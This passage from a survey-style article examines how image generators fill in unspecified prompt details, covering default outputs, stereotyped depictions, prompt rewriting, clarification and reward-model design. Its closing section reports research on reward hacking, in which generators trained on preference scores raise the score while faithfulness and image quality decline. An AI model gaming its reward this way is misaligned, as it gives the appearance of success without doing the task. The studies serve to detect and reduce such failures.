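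−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

Here *n* is the number of possible shapes and p₁ to pₙ are their shares of the images. The score is 1 if all the shapes are equally common and 0 if every image shows the same one. With two possible shapes, an 80/20 split scores 0.72 and a 98/2 split scores 0.14.

The twelve generators tested had average scores between 0.47 and 0.64. In one case, 98 percent of the cookies were round. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for "a princess at a children's party" because it consistently drew a white princess in a dress and tiara.

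A low score isn't always a fault, because the score measures how narrow a generator's output is, not whether it is narrower than users would expect. One question is which of six species a bear belongs to, and a generator would need to draw as many sun bears as grizzlies to get full marks. A person who asks for a cookie probably expects a round one, as Levinson's I heuristic predicts.

In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) distinguished what image generators draw by default from what they can draw when asked. All four generators they tested favoured wooden tables, passenger planes and perched birds when the prompt left these details open. At least some of them could draw glass tables, military planes and flying birds on request, so a lack of ability does not explain the narrow defaults.

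So far this resembles a person's default inference, which an explicit word can cancel. But an explicit word didn't always cancel the generators' defaults. When a prompt asked for a bed without pillows or without a blanket, they tended to draw the pillows or blanket anyway. One generator drew birds with closed wings by default but had trouble doing so when the prompt asked for closed wings.

Both studies trace the defaults largely to training data. People usually caption a photograph of a yellow banana "banana", leaving out the obvious colour, so a generator learns to draw yellow bananas for the prompt "banana". Rassin and colleagues gave three versions of Stable Diffusion captions from the models' own training data. The shares of each attribute in the new images correlated closely with those in the original images (0.73 to 0.88). Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between their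 scores for a generator's images and for its training images.

A generator could learn how many things to draw in the same way. A person who captions a photograph of two dogs will often write "two dogs", so most photographs captioned "a dog" probably show only one. A generator trained on them would tend to draw one dog without reasoning about what else the user could have written. Neither study seems to report how often this happens, although *GRADE* includes a question about whether a person appears alone or with others.

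Training images don't explain every default. Flying birds were fairly common in the training data that Teotia and colleagues examined, but the generator rarely drew them unless asked. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) describes the causes of limited diversity as still not well enough understood.

Some defaults also change when engineers make a generator faster. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 fast generators with the slower ones they were meant to replace, using prompts that leave an object's colour open. It measures the difference by total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in each colour's share. For example, if grey cars fall from 50 percent with the slow generator to 30 percent with the fast one, red cars rise from 20 to 40 percent, and other colours stay the same, the total variation is 0.2.

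After a correction for chance, the average differences ranged from 0.054 to 0.303. Two of the fast generators drew fewer grey objects and more warm-coloured ones, while a fast version of FLUX.1 did the opposite. Naming the colour in the prompt removed 74 to 90 percent of the difference. Any single red or grey car is faithful to "a car", and Yin and colleagues don't treat the slower generator's mix as the correct one. But changing the software didn't change what people mean by "a car", so at least some of these defaults can't reflect what users expect.

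More varied images might be less accurate. In *GRADE*, the generators that produced more diverse images also tended to leave out the requested object more often. However, *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) describes a method that made images from Qwen-Image and Sana-1.5 more diverse while barely changing how well they matched the text. A generator can therefore vary the details a prompt leaves open and still follow the stated ones about as well.

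### Words the generator does not know

Midjourney sometimes returns nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, call these "default images". They tried prompts that the generator was unlikely to recognise, including misspelt words, web addresses and Finnish words such as "hevonen" (horse). They identified ten recurring images among 440, many with surreal mixtures of women, birds and plants.

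Unlike the wooden tables, which fill in a detail that a familiar prompt leaves open, these default images appear when a prompt gives the generator too little usable information. When the researchers put the same unknown words into longer prompts with familiar ones, the images reflected the familiar words instead. "A dog on a sofa" is therefore unlikely to produce a default image.

Simonen and colleagues also showed 30 people four images with their supposed prompts and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. For two of the images, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with the nonsense word "greagoft" before generating the image.

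| Image | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| A woman in a white dress, with "greagoft" in place of the raven on her head | 5.2 |
| An image with "greagoft" in place of "leaves and flowers" | 2.7 |
| An image made from exactly the prompt shown | 4.5 |
| A default image for a prompt the generator did not know | 2.6 |

People were usually unhappy when the picture clearly differed from what the prompt led them to expect. But they were more satisfied with the picture made without the word "raven" than with the one made from its full prompt. Simonen and colleagues suggest that the picture made without the word looked almost as if a raven could be there. People may also have liked it more, since the question was about satisfaction and the four pictures had different subjects. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how much a missing detail affects faithfulness.

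### People the prompt does not describe

Defaults are most controversial when they concern gender or race. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one that leaves an attribute open, one that specifies the stereotype, and one that specifies its opposite. Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

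When the prompt left the attribute open, a vision-language model classified 52 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures as showing the stereotype and 5 percent as showing the opposite. A second, more cautious model put the figures at 37 and 3.5 percent. The researchers kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these rates don't apply to prompts in general. About a third of the 4,705 candidate scenes leaned that way.

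A generator can follow its prompts well and still produce strongly stereotyped pictures, so a measure that checks only the stated content does not detect the stereotypes. GPT Image 2 produced the most stereotyped pictures of the four generators tested on the open prompts, averaging 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, but 99.6 percent of its pictures matched the prompt.

People can disagree about whether a male mover is the faithful choice. On one view, a plain description calls for a typical example, which most people imagine as a man, and a user who wants a woman can say so. Others expect an open prompt to produce a range of people, as Hutchinson and colleagues proposed. Dai and colleagues treat the stereotyped default as a bias to reduce. Teotia and colleagues left people out of their benchmark to avoid deciding what diversity in pictures of people should look like.

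Typical output can be defended as a guess only if users can correct it. A person who hears "a woman mover" drops the assumption that the mover is a man, but an image generator doesn't always do the same. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's open-prompt pictures showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97 percent of the time, while requests for the opposite succeeded 54 percent of the time. In 31 percent of the pictures for those opposite requests, the generator still drew the stereotype.

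*T-DIG* (2026) presents a system that lets users name the attribute they want to vary. It warns that varying ethnicity or gender can counter uniform defaults but can also produce stereotyped pictures. Showing bosses of different ethnicities is not much of an improvement if each one has clichéd clothes and surroundings.

### Rewriting the prompt

Many commercial systems use prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the generator runs. Companies do not always publish their rewriting methods, so Kamath and colleagues tested rewriting with expanded prompts that the developers of the Bagel generator had released.

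One rewrite expands "a photo of two backpacks" to more than 80 words. It places the backpacks side by side on a wooden floor in soft light. One is black and smooth, and the other is navy blue and slightly rugged. Both are medium-sized, with zipped compartments and neatly placed straps. The rewrite repeats the number with "both", "first" and "second", and specifies a scene that focuses only on the two backpacks.

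Another prompt, "a photo of a dog right of a teddy bear", becomes a description of one golden retriever standing on all fours. The rewrite also mentions "the dog's fur" and "the dog's eyes", which imply that there is only one dog. The text that the generator receives now specifies the breed, the number of dogs and the number of legs. A generator that followed this text literally would produce an image that fits the pragmatic reading of the original prompt.

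Annotators judged the pictures against the original prompt, not the rewritten one. The table gives the percentage of pictures they accepted for GenEval and the percentage of requested details that were right for GenEval 2.

| Generator | GenEval: plain prompt | GenEval: rewritten | GenEval 2 details: plain prompt | GenEval 2 details: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 85.9 | 64.5 | 69.3 |
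| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 92.8 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| Flux.1-dev | 73.1 | 95.3 | 67.0 | 80.4 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 95.1 | 71.7 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 96.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Annotators accepted more pictures from every generator when prompts were rewritten, even though rewriting added details the original prompt never mentioned, such as a wooden floor or a navy blue backpack. This is weak evidence that people tolerate such additions, because rewriting also helps generators draw what the user asked for. On GenEval 2, Flux.1-dev got 80.4 percent of the requested details right with rewriting and 67.0 percent without it. These scores count only requested details, so additions could not have affected them directly. An improvement of this size could hide a small penalty for additions on the original benchmark.

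The low rejection rates are better evidence. When pictures were made from rewritten prompts, objections to added colours, surfaces and lighting could have decided at most 3.3 percent of the verdicts for Gemini and 4.7 percent for Flux.1-dev.

This limit applies only to the kinds of details the rewrites added. A photograph of two backpacks must show them in some colour and on some surface, so annotators had little reason to object. The photograph doesn't have to show a cat, and the rewrite doesn't add one. The annotators also had to answer yes or no, and people in the laboratory experiments often said "yes" to descriptions they would have marked down on a scale with more options.

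*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) sorts prompts by whether they state the important content. "Elaboration" prompts state it and only need more detail, while "reasoning" prompts, such as idioms or "a cherry tree in winter", leave it to be inferred. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the winter tree covered in spring blossom. The rewritten prompt specified bare branches, light snow and no blossoms.

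A vision-language model checked each picture against a list of requirements. Rewriting the prompts raised the share of requirements met from 69.3 to 72.1 percent for elaboration prompts, and from 37.7 to 50.8 percent for reasoning prompts. The newer Qwen-Image-2.1 gained more on both, from 76.9 to 86.2 percent and from 42.0 to 61.6 percent. Rewriting therefore helped most when the prompt implied something that the generator had failed to infer. In the cherry tree example, the generator seems to have drawn its default cherry tree and ignored what "in winter" implies about the tree.

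The two kinds of prompt also differ in how well they justify the details a rewriter adds. "Winter" implies bare branches, so a user who saw blossom would have good reason to complain, but nothing in "two backpacks" implies navy blue. If everyone who types the backpack prompt gets the same rewrite, they will all get one black backpack and one navy one, because the rewrite turns a detail they left open into a fixed instruction.

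A rewriter can vary its additions instead. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) describes a system that draws attributes at random from a collection, favoring ones that go together, and can have a language model combine them into a coherent scene. But a rewriter can vary a detail only if it detects that the prompt leaves that detail open. Dai and colleagues tested several debiasing methods, including a rewriter. The methods improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when they were given the stereotype a prompt might evoke, but by at most 2.9 points when they had to look it up themselves.

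Abdulrahman and colleagues replaced the separate rewriting step by training the part of the generator that processes text, so that a plain prompt would have nearly the same effect as its rewritten version. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this method matched the rewriter on elaboration prompts and achieved 41 percent of the rewriter's gain on reasoning prompts, with almost no extra delay. However, it produces no expanded text, so users and researchers can't check whether the system interpreted "a dog" as one dog.

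### Asking the user

A system can avoid some wrong guesses by asking users what they mean. In *Is the Elephant Flying?* (2022), Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues argue that a system shouldn't rely on common sense alone to interpret a prompt such as "an elephant and a bird flying". Common sense favours an elephant on the ground, but some users will want it to fly. A later version, *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), describes a benchmark of 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible interpretations, covering six main types of ambiguity.

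| Type | Example | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate" | Whether the plate is with the girl or on the shelf |
| Verb phrase | "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake" | Who has the cake |
| Conjunction | "The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird" | Whether the bird is red |
| Pronoun reference | "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red" | Which animal is red |
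| Omitted words | "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat." | Whether the cat eats or gets eaten |
| Fairness | "An image of a doctor" | The doctor's gender, age and skin colour |

Of the six types of prompt, only the fairness prompts leave out a detail that any picture of the subject would have to show. Sentences in the other five have two distinct meanings, and none of the six covers how many things "a" allows.

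The researchers tried two ways of getting the missing details from the user. In one, a language model wrote a question for the user, such as "Is the bird green?" In the other, it listed possible scenes and the user chose one. The system then added the answer to the prompt and sent the expanded prompt to the image generator. The small language models of the time were better at writing useful questions than at listing possible scenes.

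The researchers checked whether each picture matched an intended meaning taken from the benchmark. Human judges assessed 400 pictures, with three judges per picture, and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86). Across the human and automatic tests, clarification raised the share of faithful pictures by more than 11 percent on average. For prepositional phrases, it made the results worse, which Mehrabi and colleagues attribute to the generators' trouble with prepositions.

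The judges compared the pictures with an assigned intention, so their ratings come closer to the intent standard than most. But the person who answered the questions had been given a definite meaning beforehand. Real users may not have one, and a question can create a preference they didn't have. Someone who typed "a dog on a sofa" without thinking about how many dogs they wanted will probably answer "one" if the system asks, even if they would have been happy with two. Geurts and Pouscoulous suspected a similar effect when they asked people directly what "some" implied.

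Questions also take time, and a short prompt leaves many details open. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledge that their system isn't designed to handle every combination of ambiguities at once. A practical system has to ask only about details that are likely to matter and that it can't guess, so it still needs good defaults for the rest. The approach in *T-DIG* also reduces the number of questions, because a user who doesn't care about the breed can ask for pictures that vary in breed and then pick one.

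### Comparisons that raters seldom make

Generators also produce the pictures that people rate, so their defaults limit what the ratings can reveal. Suppose that 2 percent of a generator's pictures for "a dog on a sofa" show two dogs and the rest show one. If a rater compares two of its pictures chosen at random, the chance that exactly one of them has two dogs is

2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04.

In 1,000 such comparisons, only about 39 would pair a picture of one dog with a picture of two. The pictures in those 39 pairs would also differ in breed, lighting and quality. If the generator rarely draws a second dog, some of the second dogs may be mistakes, with merged bodies or missing legs. Raters may reject these pictures because they are badly drawn, not because they show two dogs.

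Generators often get number words wrong. On GenEval 2, Gemini and Qwen-Image each drew the requested number correctly about 70 percent of the time. At that rate, exactly one of two independent pictures for the same prompt would have the right number about 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Ratings can therefore contain plenty of evidence about how people judge pictures of four dogs for the prompt "three dogs", but very little about how they judge pictures of two dogs for "a dog".

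Rewriting a prompt before generating images can further narrow what they show. If the system expands "a dog" into a description of one golden retriever and makes two pictures from it, each will probably show a single golden retriever. The rater, who sees only the original prompt and the two pictures, then has to choose between them on grounds other than the breed or number of dogs.

More ratings of the same kind would add few useful comparisons. Researchers would do better to generate some pictures from the prompt "two dogs on a sofa" and show them to raters beside equally good pictures of one dog, under the prompt "a dog on a sofa".

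## What reward models learn from the ratings

Combining many people's choices into a single reward score can hide why they chose one picture over another. If people slightly prefer one kind of picture, training a generator on that score can make it almost stop producing the other kind.

### From 70 percent of the votes to nearly every picture

The Bradley-Terry model connects choices with scores. If r(x, c) is the reward for picture *x* and prompt *c*, the probability that a person prefers picture A to picture B is

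P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent, and a gap of 1 gives about 73 percent.

Suppose that 40 percent of raters prefer one dog to two for "a dog on a sofa", while the other 60 percent see no difference and choose at random. One dog then wins 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the time. A reward model that reproduces this result gives the one-dog picture a lead of

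ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Very different groups of raters could produce the same 70 percent preference for one dog over two. Perhaps every rater slightly preferred one dog and chose it 70 percent of the time, or perhaps 70 percent of raters always chose one dog and 30 percent always chose two. Nobody minds getting one dog in the first case, but nearly a third of people would rather get two in the second. The reward model gives the same score in both cases.

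Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator to maximize its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far its mix of pictures has moved from the original generator's. The best solution multiplies each picture's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the picture's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The odds of one dog against two are therefore multiplied by e^(0.85/β). The table assumes the original generator drew one dog and two dogs equally often.

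| Penalty strength β | Odds of one dog multiplied by | Final share of two-dog pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 16% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 0.02% |

At β = 1, the share of pictures showing two dogs equals their share of the votes. At β = 0.1, almost no pictures show two dogs, even though only 40 percent of raters cared about the number of dogs.

These figures assume that training reaches the best solution and that the pictures differ only in the number of dogs. Engineers often stop earlier, and many rescale the rewards, so a given β doesn't have the same effect in every system. Other qualities also affect the score, so a picture of two dogs can still get the higher score if it is attractive enough to make up the 0.85.

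Best-of-n selection has no such penalty, and even a tiny difference in score decides between otherwise equal pictures. If half of a generator's pictures show two dogs and the other half score slightly higher, the best of four will show two dogs only when all four do, which happens about 6 percent of the time. With eight candidates, the figure is 0.4 percent.

### Whether the score responds to the picture's content

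To learn either reading of "a dog," a reward model must give scores that depend on how many dogs the image shows. Su and colleagues tested reward models for this kind of competence by reversing the usual comparison. They compared one image's reward under two prompts, one right and one wrong, so the image's beauty couldn't explain any difference.

The prompts came from existing tests of visual understanding. Winoground, for example, pairs images with captions that mention the same things in different arrangements. Su and colleagues also measured how often each model predicted people's choices in ImageRewardDB, a collection of human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 50%.

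| Model | Human choices | Winoground | Relations (CV-Bench) | Counting (CV-Bench) | Counting (CountBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 63.4 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 73.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 85.9 |

The three older reward models were close to chance on relations and on one of the two counting tests. HPSv3 did better, but its developers built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model in the last row, which beat it at nearly everything except predicting human choices. Training on preferences raised the model's accuracy on those choices from 56.6 to 66.8 percent but lowered its Winoground score from 83.4 to 66.9.

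The base model was good at recognising whether a caption fitted an image, but this barely helped it predict which of two images people would choose; it was right 56.6 percent of the time. Either the two images often matched the prompt about equally well, or people mostly chose on other grounds. Either way, a reward model trained on these choices learns little about judging how well an image matches its prompt.

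The fixed-image test may be unfair to the older models. Ordinary training only compares images for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would not change how well the model fits the votes. A model could therefore rank images sensibly for each prompt and still fail a test that compares scores across prompts. But Su and colleagues also used MJ-Bench, which compares two generated images for the same prompt. Their own reward model, trained only on preferences, chose the image people had labelled the better match 62.4 percent of the time, so score shifts between prompts don't explain all of the weakness.

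Their remedy, CrossPairs, adds fixed-image comparisons to the training data. It is easiest to understand if we split the reward into a part a(x), which depends only on the image, and a part m(x, c), which depends on how well the image fits the prompt:

- Two images, one prompt: the gap is [a(A) − a(B)] + [m(A, c) − m(B, c)].
- One image, two prompts: the gap is m(x, c₁) − m(x, c₂).

A reward model trained on votes between two images can predict many of those votes just by learning what people find attractive. If the votes instead compare prompts for a single image, the image's attractiveness, a(x), cancels out, so the model has to learn how well the image matches the prompt.

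Su and colleagues made 37,444 of these pairs from existing datasets and mixed them with 119,765 ordinary comparisons. In one pair, the captions were "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid". Adding the pairs left accuracy on human choices at 66.3 percent, but raised the average on the visual tests from 78.4 to 85.3. Accuracy on MJ-Bench rose to 68.0 percent, and accuracy on its counting questions rose from 66.1 to 75.0 percent.

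The effect on generators was larger. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score fell from about 46 percent after 10 rounds of training with the preference-only reward model to about 39 percent after 50. With the CrossPairs reward model, it reached 61.5 percent. Two reward models that predict votes equally well can therefore have opposite effects on a generator's faithfulness.

These tests don't show which reading a reward model has learned, because most of the wrong captions are false on any reading. A literal reader and a pragmatic reader would both reject "a red mug with black liquid" for a black mug of red liquid. Another test adds an object to the caption that isn't in the image, which also makes the caption false. The unrequested cat is the opposite case, since it is in the image but not in the prompt, and the prompt is still true.

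The counting pairs in the training data are a partial exception. Su and colleagues made each wrong caption by changing the correct number by one, so an image of three dogs might come with the wrong caption "two dogs". That caption is true if "two" means "at least two". Training on such pairs favours the exact reading of number words, but it doesn't directly teach the model anything about "a".

### A test that would separate the readings

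A researcher could find out how a reward model treats "a dog" by using two pictures and two prompts. The pictures should be the same except that one shows one dog on the sofa and the other shows two. Let D(c) be the reward gap between them for prompt *c*:

D(c) = r(one dog, c) − r(two dogs, c).

The test then compares the gaps for two prompts:

T = D("a dog on a sofa") − D("at least one dog on a sofa").

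Subtracting within D removes any amount that the model adds to every score for a prompt. Subtracting one D from the other removes any amount that it adds to the one-dog picture's score whatever the prompt, because the same two pictures appear in both. The similar test of VQAScore described earlier needed only one picture because VQAScore is a probability and needs no training on votes, whereas a trained reward model has no such fixed scale.

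The table shows what four imaginary reward models would do. The middle columns give D for each prompt, and all the numbers are invented.

| Reward model | "a dog" | "at least one dog" | "exactly one dog" | "two dogs" | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Pragmatic | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Ignores number, favours uncluttered pictures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Literal, but favours uncluttered pictures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | −1.2 | 0 |

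The last three models all score one dog above two for "a dog", so that result alone can't show that a model has learned the pragmatic reading. Only the second has a positive T. The prompt "two dogs" shows that the third model hasn't learned it, because it still scores the picture with one dog higher.

The choice of comparison phrase could distort the result. Few people would ask for "at least one dog" unless they expected more than one, as Levinson's M heuristic predicts for unusual wording. If the reward model has learned this, it will favour two dogs for that phrase, and T will be positive even if the model treats "a dog" literally. If "at least" has little effect on the model's scores, the model may treat the phrase as "one dog", which would hide a pragmatic reading of "a dog".

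It would help to try several phrases, such as "one or more dogs", and to use "exactly one dog" as a second reference point. The researcher could then place "a dog" on a scale where 0 means the same gap as "at least one dog" and 1 means the same gap as "exactly one dog". The pragmatic model in the table would score 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

People could take the same test by choosing between the two pictures under each prompt. If 70 percent chose one dog for "a dog" and 55 percent chose it for "at least one dog", the Bradley-Terry formula would give a human T of

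ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.65.

A reward model with a T similar to the raters' would have learned their average reading, at least for these pictures. Repeating the test with "a street with a car" would show whether the model had also learned that people care less about the number of cars in that prompt. However, a positive T could reflect typicality as easily as implicature.

### Tests of implicature in existing models

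*The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference* (Cho and Maeng, 2025) used a similar design to test two vision-language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each picture showed eight boxes, four of which visibly contained an object such as an apple. All eight boxes were open in one version, and two were closed in the other. The models answered "true" or "false" when asked whether a sentence was appropriate for the picture. The sentences said there were "four apples", "at least four apples" or "more than three apples" in the boxes. The experiment had 70 sets of pictures and sentences, each run ten times.

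If "four" means "at least four", closed boxes can't make "four apples" false, because four apples are already visible. If it means "exactly four", the closed boxes leave the answer uncertain. GPT-4o accepted "four apples" less often when two boxes were closed, as expected if "four" means "exactly four". Closing the boxes made no detectable difference to how often Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted the sentence. But even with all the boxes open, Gemini accepted "four apples" less often than the other two sentences. Neither reading easily explains this, and it may mean that Gemini had trouble with the pictures.

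Both models accepted "at least four" more readily than "more than three", although four visible apples make both sentences true. The test with dogs may therefore also give different values of T for two comparison phrases with the same literal meaning. Cho and Maeng didn't give the task to people, so we can't tell from their results how far either model was from human judgment.

Most research on implicature in AI models uses text alone. Paloma Jeretic and colleagues published an early test set, IMPPRES, in 2020. In its implicature task, as *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes it, the model is given a premise and a hypothesis containing a word that can trigger a scalar implicature, and judges how the hypothesis relates to the premise. For example, it might have to say whether "Not all the dogs are asleep" follows from "Some of the dogs are asleep", which it doesn't on a literal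 reading.

Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, tested two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 198 sentences with "some", such as "Some information should be secret". They measured whether each model's internal representation of the sentence was closer to that of the same sentence with "not all" or with "possibly all". "Not all" was closer in 170 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. This is weak evidence that the models infer "not all" from "some", because "possibly all information" is an unusual phrase and its representation may have been more distant for that reason.

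Results for "some" may not extend to other words. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) notes that people readily infer "not all" from "some" but seldom infer "not hot" from "warm", and warns that pushing a model towards pragmatic readings in general could make it draw inferences that people draw only weakly. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that testing only "some" and "all" may overestimate a model's ability. Researchers would have to measure separately how strongly people infer "not two dogs" from "a dog".

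A model's reading can also change with the amount of reasoning it does. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested 40 openly available models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. When they did so, 30 of them read "some", "or" or both more literally. Four became less literal, five showed no significant change, and one shifted only when it had to answer yes or no. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave pragmatic readings less often than at minimal effort, by 20.6 percentage points for "some" and 18.8 points for "or". Reasoning affected other types of inference differently, so the result may not hold for "a".

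This matters for image generation because many reward models start as language or vision-language models. HPSv3 started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Ban and colleagues built theirs from a newer Qwen model. If people's votes include few comparisons between images with one dog and images with two, the reward model may keep its base model's reading of "a dog". A developer could then change how the system treats the second dog by replacing the base model or letting it reason for longer, without collecting any new votes.

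Some systems use a vision-language model as the judge without training it on votes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges on pairs of images, each made up of an original and an edited copy. Some edits introduced an error, such as turning one chair into many. Others didn't contradict the prompt, so the score should have stayed the same. People checked which kind each edit was.

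When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the images one at a time with a simple instruction, it barely distinguished errors from harmless edits. Its score stayed the same for 46.2 percent of the errors and 54.7 percent of the harmless edits. It caught more errors when it compared the images side by side on several named criteria, failing to pick the original in only 17.7 percent of the pairs with an error. But it treated the two images as equally good in only 14.2 percent of the pairs with a harmless edit.

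People in the laboratory experiments showed a similar pattern. They accepted an underinformative sentence on its own but chose the simpler picture in a direct comparison. A judge that nearly always picks a winner could rank a picture lower because of a harmless second dog. Khan and colleagues' benchmark can't show whether that would be a mistake, because the answer depends on whether the people who checked the edits would have said that a second dog contradicts "a dog".

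### Separate rewards for requests and additions

Ban and colleagues' system avoids asking a single score to do everything. It adds three rewards for each picture:

R = z_preference + z_requested + g × z_additions.

The rewards come from the votes, the checklist of requested content and the checklist against additions. Each *z* is a reward minus its batch average, divided by its standard deviation, so that no reward dominates just because its scale is larger. The switch *g* is 1 for prompts that an automatic classifier labels "strict" and 0 for all others.

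The switch exists because additions are sometimes welcome. Ban and colleagues give the example of a prompt for a country road in an Impressionist style. A woman or some flowers would be a reasonable artistic addition, so the penalty shouldn't apply. But a strict prompt might ask for a spaceship in pixel art with no background. The classifier labelled about 31 percent of the roughly 10,000 training prompts strict, 44 percent neutral and 24 percent open.

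If "a dog on a sofa" is an open prompt, the choice between a picture with one dog and a picture with two depends on the votes, unless the checklist of requested content includes a question about number. If the prompt is strict, the system also checks the picture for prominent objects that nobody requested, and the judge has to decide whether the second dog is one of them.

To check the labels, two of the researchers classified 400 prompts themselves. They agreed with the classifier on whether a prompt was strict 89.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent if it had always answered "not strict". The classifier found 100 of the 122 prompts that the researchers considered strict. But both researchers helped design the categories, so they may agree with the classifier more often than ordinary users would. Nobody asked the users who wrote the prompts.

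The next table shows how training with different rewards affected the generator FLUX.2-dev. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons that the trained version won against the original, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with two preference models, their own and the older PickScore.

| Rewards used | With Ban and colleagues' preference model | With PickScore |
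|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 57.7 |
| Both, plus the penalty for every prompt | 60.5 | 52.0 |
| Both, plus the penalty for strict prompts only | 64.2 | 58.1 |

Penalising additions for every prompt was worse than penalising them only for strict prompts, and with PickScore it was worse than having no penalty. The advantage of the selective penalty over no penalty is less certain, and was only 0.4 points with PickScore. On 791 prompts from another collection, the win rate was 56.3 percent with the selective penalty, 55.6 percent with no penalty, and 49.9 percent with the penalty for every prompt. Each result comes from a single training run, and a model rather than a person did the judging.

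The pictures help explain these numbers. In one example, applying the penalty to every prompt removed unwanted decoration but also reduced the background to flat white. When another prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator trained without the penalty also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such objects make the requested content easier to recognise. A wooden horse is more likely than shapes in steam to get a clear "yes" on a checklist question about whether the picture contains toys.

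*POET* (2025) instructs the judge not to count unmentioned content against an image unless it overwhelms the main focus. This rule depends on how prominent the addition is in the picture, while Ban and colleagues' switch depends on the prompt. Under *POET*'s rule, a small dog asleep in the corner of the room would be acceptable, and forty dogs on the floor probably would not. A second dog of the same size on the sofa would be borderline.

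The designers set all of these rules themselves rather than learning them from the votes. They decided when additions should count, wrote that decision into a classifier or an instruction, and then checked whether the resulting generator won more comparisons.

### What happens when generators chase the score

Reward hacking is training that raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the pictures stopped improving and then got worse. The trained generator did worse than the original on faithfulness, and its results declined further with more training. People had voted for both attractive and accurate pictures, and attractive ones were apparently easier for the generator to produce.

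A reward model's preference for a certain look can override even explicit instructions. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a prompt asked for a flat vector logo on a white background, and a generator trained with HPSv3 returned a photorealistic portrait on a black one. Ban and colleagues also found cases where prompts that named another style produced photographic pictures. Neither result fits a literal or pragmatic reading of the prompt, because the user had stated the style.

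Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards, including HPS (a reward model trained on human preferences), an object detector, and a model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Each reward mainly improved the qualities it measured. Training on HPS made pictures more colourful but less accurate, while the other two made them more accurate but less attractive. Combining HPS with the detector reduced these effects but did not remove them.

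All the rewards allowed badly formed objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body with a bear's head. Training on the detector or the matching model also tended to produce duplicated or distorted objects, including in pictures for "a photo of a cow". A detector that only checks for a cow does not penalize a second one. These duplicates aren't evidence of how people understand "a cow", because neither reward measured that.

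Hong and colleagues then collected 202 pairs of images, each with a well-formed image and an obviously flawed one. HPS gave the well-formed image a higher score in only 53 percent of the pairs. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A model that misses such flaws hasn't learned the defaults that people apply to unmentioned details, such as the number of legs on a dog.

Their solution was an additional reward, ArtifactReward, which comes from asking a vision-language model a carefully tuned question about unrealistic flaws. It scored the well-formed image higher in about 80 percent of the pairs, and generators trained with it made more realistic pictures. However, the question doesn't include the user's prompt, so the reward would probably penalise a three-legged dog even if the user had asked for one.

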